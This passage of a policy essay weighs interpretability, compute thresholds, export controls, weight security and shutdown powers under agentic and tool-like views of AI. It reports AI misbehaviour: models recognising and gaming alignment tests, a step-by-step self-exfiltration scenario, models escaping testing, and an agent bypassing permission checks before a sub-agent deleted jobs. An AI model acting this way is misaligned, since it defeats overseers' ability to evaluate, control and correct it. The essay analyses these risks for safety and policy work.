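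Probes don't obviously extend to goals, because training a probe requires examples with known answers. Researchers can label statements about Paris as true or false, but they have no independent list of a model's goals. Chalmers describes another approach, identifying a goal by its effects. Roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about, assuming its beliefs were true. This approach also requires identifying the system's beliefs, which researchers can't yet do reliably outside small artificial worlds such as a game board.

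Chalmers uses "goal" even for systems without minds. In his sense, a thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 70 degrees. This lets people with opposing pictures use the word without first settling whether machines have minds. But the agentic picture is about a different kind of goal, since the thermostat's goal is set by its owner and leads to only one kind of action. Better evidence for the agentic picture would be an internal pattern that persists across many tasks and leads to different actions in each, so that altering the pattern changes all of them together. The evidence would be stronger still if people had tried to train the pattern away and failed.

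The planted motive in the Marks model comes close to this, since it lay behind dozens of habits. But to win the 2026 version of the audit, an auditor had to show that the model *knew* its habits exploited errors in reward models. In Chalmers's terms that is a belief, and a model could have it without pursuing high scores. The auditors could reasonably infer that the model did pursue them because they also saw it acting on the biases. If the model had so far behaved well, they would have had evidence only of the belief.

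Better definitions might help here. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that philosophers should work on the field's open problems alongside its engineers. Chalmers hopes for a *thought log*, a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and probabilities, and expects developing one to be a long-term project.

### Can anyone understand a model well enough?

Some critics doubt that interpretability can do much for safety under either picture. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. He suspects that the algorithms inside models are messy, so a description simple enough for people to follow will be wrong in some cases, while safety may require one that holds 99.999% of the time. He would choose reliability over understanding. He adds that people use regulations and contracts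 to constrain companies they don't fully understand.

The comparison with companies can also support the other side. To decide whether a company intended to deceive its customers, a court reads internal emails and questions employees, which is closer to interpretability than to testing the company's products.

Hendrycks and Hiscott object to *mechanistic* interpretability, which tries to work out a model's algorithms from its neurons and the connections between them. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph. Any explanation that short must leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

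Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but the highlighted parts hardly changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. A DeepMind team spent months finding the neurons behind one task in a large model, and those neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". They would rather study patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. But that would also explain behaviour from a model's internals, so they object to only one approach to interpretability.

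The argument about size is a convincing objection to trying to explain a whole model, but many safety questions are much narrower. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has come to a similar view. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reported in September 2025 that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. In December the team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. It now starts from a concrete problem and tries the simplest method first. Nanda used an example from Anthropic in a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

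When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on two prompts to find a pattern that corresponded to being tested, then subtracted that pattern while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did no better than this simple comparison. Google DeepMind warns that it is hard to show that such an intervention removed the model's recognition of the test rather than disturbing the model in some other way.

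Both camps can use this result. Someone who fears concealed goals will worry about what else the model hides, while someone who sees it as a tool has learned that its test scores don't predict its behaviour in use. The problem extends beyond alignment tests. Using a new tool, Anthropic found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

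Work in 2026 has therefore weakened the claim that interpretability produces nothing useful, but the field is still not close to the "brain scan" for AI that Amodei hoped for. He said Anthropic was aiming to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, reports that current tools give AI auditors no clear advantage. These tools include *activation oracles*, which answer plain-language questions about a model's activations.

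Interpretability tools can be useful even if they are unreliable. Barak suggests using them to check which of two training methods leads to more deception, which only requires that the tools make similar errors with both. Concluding that a model has no hidden goals is much harder, because the auditor must know how often the tools miss one, and so far researchers can measure that only for goals they planted themselves.

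## Does compute governance work whether or not AI systems have goals?

Evaluators and interpretability researchers need a model to study. Compute governance can take effect before anyone has trained one, because it acts on the chips, data centres and computation that training requires. The argument that it is neutral between the two pictures goes like this:

1. Whether a criminal or the model itself is behind an attack, someone first has to train a powerful model.
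2. Training one takes an enormous amount of computation.
3. Computation happens on physical chips, which governments can count and keep from certain buyers.
4. A government can therefore delay or prevent the training of a powerful model without knowing whether the model would have goals.

Compute governance addresses only harm that requires a powerful model. Epic's sepsis predictor caused harm without needing a giant data centre, and gradual disempowerment could come from many moderately capable models used throughout the economy.

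The argument also leaves out the downsides of a limit, including the loss of whatever good the prevented models would have done. People who hold the non-agentic picture expect a strict limit to prevent fewer dangers, so they are more likely to regret it. A requirement to report large training runs to the government has much smaller downsides, and few people on either side would regret it.

### Is computing power still easy to govern?

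In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the standard account of why chips are a good place to intervene. They argued that computing power can be detected and measured, that people can be denied access to it, and that only a few suppliers make the chips. Access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder to restrict. As of 2026, some of these claims have held up better than others.

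The point about suppliers has held up best. A few companies still dominate the design of AI chips, their manufacture, and the machines that print circuits on them. The US government relies on this concentration in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that chip factories must presume that advanced chips from designers without US approval are restricted data-centre chips. The new rule gives the factories fewer ways to show otherwise.

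Excluding a buyer has been harder. A company that can't import chips may rent them in another country over the internet or buy them through a foreign subsidiary. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies then obtained advanced Nvidia chips without the required licences, through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, responded in May 2026 with guidance that companies headquartered in China still needed licences for chips outside China. A spokesperson told Quartz that this had been so since 2023.

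A government can in principle keep chips from particular users, but only while it consistently wants to, and US policy has changed direction. In January 2026, the US government stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China, and began to review applications case by case. Exporters must meet strict conditions, including checks on customers and on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The government tightened the rules on remote access in November.

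Larger training runs are easier to detect. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations (single additions or multiplications) a second during training. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy about 32,000 of these chips for three months and draw something like 45 megawatts, as much as a town, so inspectors would be very unlikely to miss it. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need a tenth of the chips and power over the same period, and a developer could also spread it over several sites.

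### How a compute threshold works

Because computation is quantifiable, lawmakers can use it to decide which models to regulate. For a language model, the number of operations in training is approximately

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, the learned numbers that the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it.

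Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 2.4 \times 10^{25}$$

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. California's law on advanced AI (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers have to publish a report on any new model above that threshold, and the largest developers also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The example model's training took 2.4 times the European threshold but less than a quarter of California's. Doubling both its parameters and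 its training text would bring the total to 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, still just below California's threshold.

Lawmakers have to decide which computation counts toward a legal threshold, as well as how high to set it. California includes any later training by the developer, such as *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The preamble to the European law also mentions computation used to generate artificial training text.

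A developer knows all these figures, but outsiders have to guess them. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, was among those who had to revise an estimate. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he explained that he had guessed about 650 billion parameters for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, with 120 tokens of text per parameter, which the formula turns into 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. His new guess was 450 billion parameters with 60 tokens each, or about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Both guesses fit what outsiders can observe reasonably well, but only the first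 is above California's threshold.

### Why thresholds wear out

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. To measure how fast this happens, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a single scale, which allowed them to compare models that had never taken the same test. Efficiency improved about sixfold a year on their estimate, faster than the threefold improvement that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had given in January of that year. If *g* is the yearly improvement, a capability that takes *C*<sub>0</sub> operations today will take

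$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

after *t* years. The table starts from a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The last column shows how many H100 chips it would take to finish the training in three months.

| Years later | Operations needed, threefold improvement | Operations needed, sixfold improvement | H100 chips, sixfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 |
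| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 900 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 150 |

At the faster rate, the computation needed to train a model that would have been right at California's threshold falls below the European threshold after about 15 months. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year as it did the year before. With a sixfold gain in efficiency, the cost of the same capability falls nearly eightfold every year.

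The table may exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up, because some new methods help a lot in large training runs and hardly at all in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a new design makes a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations four times as efficient but a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations only 1.1 times as efficient. If much of the sixfold improvement comes from such methods, someone with 900 chips won't get all of it.

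Still, the history of Claude fits the table fairly well. According to Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10<sup>26</sup> model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison 2025). Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were still under 10<sup>26</sup>, including some that were the most capable in the world when released. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models probably did exceed it. SB 53 doesn't require a report on a model below 10<sup>26</sup>, however capable the model is.

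Reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has learned to predict text, further weakens the link between computation and ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports some of the figures Kaplan published. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The models were tested under slightly different conditions, so small gaps between scores may not mean much.

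Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, warned of much of this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small new models often beat large old ones, and developers can greatly improve a finished model with little extra computation. At the time, no released model had reached 10<sup>26</sup>, so that threshold covered none of the models already in use. She wanted thresholds that change with the field, and measures of risk that combine computation with other evidence.

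Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter. Computation is easy to measure, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and models trained with more of it are usually more capable. In their view, a model above the threshold should get closer scrutiny, and other evidence, such as capability evaluations, should determine what precautions it needs.

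That defence works well against the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, since evaluators can clear them at the next stage. It works less well when a threshold misses dangerous models, because they never reach that stage. Hooker's criticism therefore looks stronger after Kaplan's disclosure than it did in 2024, at least against a fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The European threshold is lower and misses fewer models, and the European Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model below it.

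Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but then they would regulate more and more developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this objection in November 2026 to a proposed American threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. He said the threshold was about a hundredth of what leading models use and would favour rich laboratories over small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If most Claude models took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, his figure may be too high for many leading models, but his point about small developers doesn't depend on it.

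Lawmakers who set a compute threshold also have to decide what it is for. If they worry about one particular ability, such as helping novices make a virus, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If they worry about abilities that no model has shown before, it should follow the leading models, and could rise if developers spend more on training. People can have either worry whether or not they think AI systems have goals. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

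### What each side would do with the same lever

The agency dispute starts to divide people once a government can see and control large amounts of computation and has to choose what to do with it. Those who hold the agentic picture often want a cap, so that nobody trains a system they cannot control. Dean and Larsen, who both helped write *AI 2027*, propose a way to slow AI development without switching off any chips in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Each company would log all its computation, including the user, chip type, model and purpose, and publish how much went into making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20% of the company's computation, and just over half goes to serving customers.

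A cap gives companies a reason to cheat, for instance by labelling research as customer service. Dean and Larsen think their basic system of logs would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that extra auditing could reduce the error to as low as about 6%, even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors.

How much error is acceptable depends partly on how someone pictures the risk from AI. Someone who fears a takeover may think that one hidden training run could be enough, and would find a system that catches most of them inadequate. Anthropic's disclosure therefore alarmed some people on LessWrong. *backslashN's Shortform* discusses Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI in which developers would publish their new methods, on the theory that monitors would be watching every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If training a leading model takes less computation than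 people thought, smaller groups of chips become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities require, which may still be a lot.

Someone who mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival country can accept much more leakage. Export controls that delay the rival by six months still help, even if smugglers get thousands of chips through.

Caps can also change how developers train their models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Such a limit doesn't restrict reinforcement learning, and Radar Digital reports Kaplan's concern that developers would respond by doing more of it, creating new risks for alignment. People who hold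 the agentic picture have a particular reason to share that concern, because they often suspect that rewarding a model for results gives it goals. On the non-agentic picture, the shift would matter mainly if it made the model more capable or more prone to malfunction. Kaplan would rather judge the finished model by its abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributed to developing the next system, with outside evaluators checking the results.

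California may take a similar approach. In November 2026, its governor published recommendations that include a power to limit AI systems that design their own successors. The recommendations, which are not yet law, would restrict a particular use of computation rather than the total amount. A person could support this whether or not they think AI systems have goals, since people might lose track of AI development in such a process even if none of the systems had goals.

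Both sides also have reasons to want cloud companies to check who rents their chips, but they worry about different customers. On the non-agentic picture, the worry is a criminal or a hostile government. On the agentic picture, it could also be an AI system that has obtained money and wants to run copies of itself. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. If each parameter takes up one byte, a model with 200 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes of memory, and three H100s have 240. A cloud company that checked only customers who rented hundreds of chips would miss an AI system renting three. But checking everyone who rented three would impose paperwork and a loss of privacy on many students and small businesses, because of a danger that people on the non-agentic side don't believe in.

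Many people on the non-agentic side are more concerned that a few companies already own most of the chips. They might want governments to pay for public data centres or enforce competition law, which would put powerful computers in more hands. Requiring a licence to train large models would tend to do the opposite, which is one reason Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are wary of nonproliferation. Controls on training also do little to stop a criminal from using a model that someone else has already trained.

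### The American rule on remote access

The rule of November 2026 is a good example of compute governance that does not depend on whether AI systems have goals. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they are not allowed to buy. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or a parent company with headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The government also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips could reach unauthorised users. Companies with headquarters in the United States can be exempt from these added requirements.

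"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, whether they are in one data centre or several that work together. At the speed assumed earlier, a customer just under the limit could perform a little under 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year. That is close to the European threshold, and the limit will weaken in the same way. If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, a customer with the same 760 chips will then be able to train a model that would have taken nearly 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations when the rule began.

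BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and to stop anyone from exploiting sensitive technology in ways that threaten US national security. It calls the chips "super intelligence" chips but doesn't suggest that a superintelligent system might have aims of its own. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as part of a long effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power for the most advanced models, because those models matter for the economic and military contest between the US and China. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights.

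Someone who holds the agentic picture might still welcome the rule. If it slows Chinese developers, American companies may feel less pressure to hurry, and fewer companies would be close to building a system that nobody can control. But the rule could also make China less willing to join an agreement to limit training, which many people who hold the agentic picture consider necessary. The rule doesn't restrict dangerous training runs in the United States, where companies train the strongest models, and it wouldn't affect an AI system that rented one server through an American company.

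## Does securing model weights protect against both thieves and the model itself?

Compute governance makes a powerful model hard to train, but someone who copies a finished model doesn't have to train anything. Training the example model with 200 billion parameters would occupy about 7,700 H100 chips for three months, while a copy of its weights would run on three chips. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study by Sella Nevo and five co-authors (2024), explains that a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might work it out from them. The study cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimate that running a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words.

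Stealing the weights also lets a thief bypass the developer's safeguards. The developer's filters run on its own servers and aren't part of the stolen file, and anyone with the weights can remove the model's trained refusals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could then distribute the unrestricted version widely.

If AI systems have goals, a model might want to copy itself to a computer its developer doesn't control. It would need the same file as a thief and would have to get it past some of the same barriers, so weight security looks like a good candidate for a safety measure that doesn't depend on whether models have goals.

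### RAND's five levels

Nevo and his co-authors interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes, each with all the abilities of the class below, and defined a security level for each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers | Multifactor login, a log of access to the weights |
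| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual hackers, skilled groups pursuing low-priority targets | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Software for using the weights that makes copying them hard, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies of the top nations, which can mount over 100 such operations a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
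| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that matter most to them | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND's 2024 study called level 5 "currently not possible". In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since tried to turn that level into a standard for data centres.

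### Where the companies stand

The most detailed public evidence is about Anthropic. In May 2025, it introduced stronger protections for its weights against non-state attackers. Its February 2026 risk report listed the attackers the company did not expect to stop: state programmes that target it specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. In August, the company added that no leading developer could stop such attackers, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

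RAND's level 3 includes insiders, so Anthropic's stated aim falls somewhat short of it. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that outside reviewers had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story. The rating is plausible for Anthropic because it fits the company's own account, but the public evidence on OpenAI is thinner.

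According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to stopping crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, although at least one leading model had leaked before then. The lack of known thefts isn't very reassuring, because many of RAND's experts said that the public never learns of most attacks by the best-resourced states.

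### A model that copies itself

In an April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes how *self-exfiltration* might happen:

1. The model copies its weights, or another model's, to an outside server.
2. It sets up the software it needs to run there.
3. It pays for more computing power, or steals it.
4. It keeps operating where nobody monitors it.

Anthropic considered this unlikely because it had found no coherent hidden goals in the model and thought that running such an operation undetected was near or beyond the model's abilities. It rated its weight security as only a "weak" mitigating factor, and relied more on the model's apparent lack of motive and the limited damage an escaped copy could do. Neither would necessarily hold for a more capable model.

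A model could copy out its own weights without having goals of its own. Anthropic thinks the most likely cause would be a reckless shortcut, in which a model working on a long, difficult task copies itself out because that helps it finish. Someone who sees AI as a tool can call this a malfunction and still want to prevent it. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped internal testing. Escaping from a test is not the same as copying the weights, however.

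Self-copying could also lead to ordinary theft. Anthropic points out that an escaped copy might sit on a poorly protected server, where criminals could steal it even if the model never managed to do anything there.

The two threats differ because a thief usually has to get in, while a model that writes code for its developer is already inside. RAND's level 2 doesn't cover insiders, so a company at that level can't claim to be protected against its own model. The RAND scale also ranks operations by humans and has no category for models, whose skills may improve with each version. A developer that stayed at level 3 for several years could therefore become less secure against its own models.

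A developer also learns different things from failed thefts and failed escapes. After it stops one group of state hackers, another may try the next week. But copies of a model share the same weights, so one copy's failed escape is a warning about all of them. If monitoring caught 30% of escape attempts, and each attempt were independent, the chance of missing ten in a row would be about 3%. This helps only if the early attempts fail, because a single success puts a copy beyond the developer's reach.

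### Defences against one threat or both

Limiting outgoing data is the clearest example of a defence against both thieves and the model itself, because the time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the transfer rate, whoever is copying it. Copying the example model's 200 gigabytes takes a little over three minutes at a gigabyte a second, more than two days at a megabyte a second, and almost eight months at ten kilobytes a second, which gives the developer time to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a defence meant to slow covert copying from minutes or hours to days or years. But a commercial model also has to send answers to its customers. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought limits could be very useful without much effect on legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

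Reducing the number of access points also helps against both threats. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought such a strict limit was unnecessary or impractical. A company that limits access also has to count its AI agents, since an employee who loses access may have an agent that keeps it. Restricting access has a drawback in either case, because interpretability researchers and outside evaluators often need to work with the weights. RAND proposes giving people interfaces that let them use the weights without being able to copy them.

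Hardware isolation matters more as attackers become more skilled. At level 4, RAND no longer trusts software alone to enforce the most important rules. This makes sense against state hackers, who may know of software flaws nobody else has found, and against a model that is very good at finding such flaws. The experts strongly supported *confidential computing*, in which a chip protects data even while processing it, but in 2024 it was not ready for routine use with AI models.

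Logging records what people and models do, but only where it is switched on. In its August report, Anthropic described an employee's AI agent that started other agents without the usual permission checks. One of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. An investigator would have the same difficulty if a person had deleted the jobs.

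Some shared defences work against a model only if people stay involved. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights, which makes it harder for one corrupt employee to take them. If both employees let the same AI system decide what to approve, the company has one reviewer instead of two. This is plausible, since according to Anthropic's February report, most users of its coding tool automatically approve the tool's changes to code.

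Other defences mainly address one threat. Vetting staff, testing their integrity and protecting executives from coercion all help against spies, but do little about a model that needs no human help. Keeping a model from administering the systems that hold its weights is mainly a defence against the model, though it has some value against thieves, who might trick an AI agent into helping them. But it also means giving up a lot of useful work, so someone who doubts that models have goals may reasonably think it is not worth the loss.

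Anthropic's April report considers a *rogue internal deployment*, in which a model runs an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's own chips. A limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop this, because the weights never leave the company's systems. Monitoring how the chips are used might reveal such a copy, as well as an employee running a model without permission.

### What a locked file leaves open

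Most of these measures are useful to a developer that plans to keep its weights closed, whether or not AI systems have goals. But they don't help decide whether the weights should be closed, and people who disagree about whether AI systems have goals often disagree about this too. The RAND study treats that decision as separate, and says that securing particular copies has no value once a model is public.

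Securing model weights preserves the choice of whether to publish them, because a developer can publish closed weights later but can't take back stolen ones. Nevo makes a similar argument in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national programme that would give the United States the option of protecting AI systems from the most capable states if that became important. The case for starting early is strong because securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

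How much securing a model's weights protects the public also depends on what others can already obtain. If a similar model becomes public within months, securing the weights protects the public only until then. That delay can still be valuable. Anthropic held back its model Mythos 5, which is unusually good at hacking, and set up a joint project to secure critical software. But the ai.rud.is blogger thinks equally capable models, such as GLM 5.3, are already freely available. If so, locking up Mythos 5 protects Anthropic's business more than it protects computers from attack.

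People can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In *distillation*, a developer collects one model's answers and uses them to train another. In September 2026, three US security agencies said that six companies based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Direct attempts may be fairly easy to stop, but it is harder to prevent companies from buying other people's conversations with a model, as Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

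Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent distillation. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts. At 50 kilobytes each, they would total half a gigabyte, one four-hundredth the size of the example model's weights. Anthropic instead shows users summaries of a model's reasoning, and has a smaller model shorten some of the text the main model writes between steps of a task. In Anthropic's tests, these changes clearly reduced how much other models learned about coding and hacking from the transcripts, but the results for biology were mixed. The company calls the defences "not yet highly robust".

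If AI systems are agents with goals, distillation may also spread a model's tendencies along with its abilities. Anthropic's April report says that training new models on Mythos Preview's outputs often passes on its propensities. If that also holds for other companies' models, a model's bad tendencies could spread through its answers even if its weights stayed secure.

Know-how can leak too, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some of the ideas behind a model can get out in a brief conversation. Weight security is therefore less useful while these other routes are open. Closing them makes weight security more important because, as Anthropic observes, attackers who can no longer get what they want through a model's answers have more reason to steal the weights.

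## Is the ability to shut AI down a neutral safeguard?

A developer that has kept its model's weights secure can still switch the model off. This ability seems agency-neutral, because if a model is attacking hospitals, people will want to stop it whether a criminal is directing it, it has aims of its own, or it has malfunctioned. But "stopping AI" can mean anything from disconnecting one chatbot to closing a country's data centres, and the case for neutrality is much stronger for small shutdowns than for large ones.

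### Four levels of halting

| What someone stops | What has to exist beforehand | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| One deployed system, such as a hospital's scheduling assistant | Passwords and access keys that staff can cancel, a fallback such as older software, a person on duty who may order the stop | The organisation that uses it |
| One model everywhere it runs | A full inventory of running copies, contracts that let the developer cut customers off, fallbacks for critical customers, a named executive and a deputy | Every user at once |
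| A training run | Saved copies of the model's progress, a list of staff and programs already using the unfinished model, someone outside the project who can stop it | The developer |
| AI activity across a sector or country | A register of chips and data centres, inspectors, legal powers, usually an agreement with other countries | Much of the economy |

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) worked out how a company could stop or restrict a model it offers over the internet. Their main advice is to have many options short of a shutdown. A company can ban particular users, limit how many requests anyone may send, filter out dangerous answers, disconnect the model from tools such as a web browser, or forbid high-stakes uses.

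They illustrate this with two invented cases. In one, a company learns that AI agents built on its model are helping to destabilise a small country's government. It cuts the number of requests customers can send each hour, but exempts emergency services and energy companies it had listed beforehand. In the other, outsiders use a leaked rival model to get past a company's filters faster than it can repair them. The company considers keeping the service open for trusted customers, but the attackers could hack those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

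Customers who depend on a model need a fallback, such as an earlier version, ordinary software or human staff. This gets harder to arrange as people forget how to do the work themselves. O'Brien and colleagues add that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be safer to limit AI's role than to plan for its sudden absence.

The company also has to decide who can order a stop. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull a cord to halt production. Restarting can be much harder. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in several countries to resume its COVID-19 vaccine trials after a participant in one of them fell ill. An AI company could similarly let many employees stop a model but only a few restart it. OpenAI's delays in stopping the models that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 suggest that AI companies should also rehearse shutdowns.

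Pausing a training run is comparatively cheap because the training program regularly saves its progress and can resume later. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 32,000 chips idle would cost about $1.5 million a day. Hardly anyone outside the company would notice the pause. But pausing the run doesn't stop copies of the unfinished model that employees are already using.

A halt across a whole country or the world is a much bigger undertaking. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the tools governments would need and rates how ready each one is. According to the paper, tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres face no technical obstacles, but chips that report their own location don't yet work even as prototypes. Most of the plans it examines depend on some tools that are far from ready. It adds that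 limits on training come too late once a dangerous model exists, and governments would then have to restrict the model's use instead.

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that people could lose control of AI, give four reasons for being able to halt it: AI systems pursuing unintended goals, misuse, war between states, and extreme concentration of power. Only the first assumes that AI systems have goals. But the researchers acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, and someone worried mainly about concentrated power could reasonably regret that expansion even if nobody ever ordered a halt. Governments' ability to halt AI is therefore a no-regret measure only for people who trust those governments.

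### Circuit breakers

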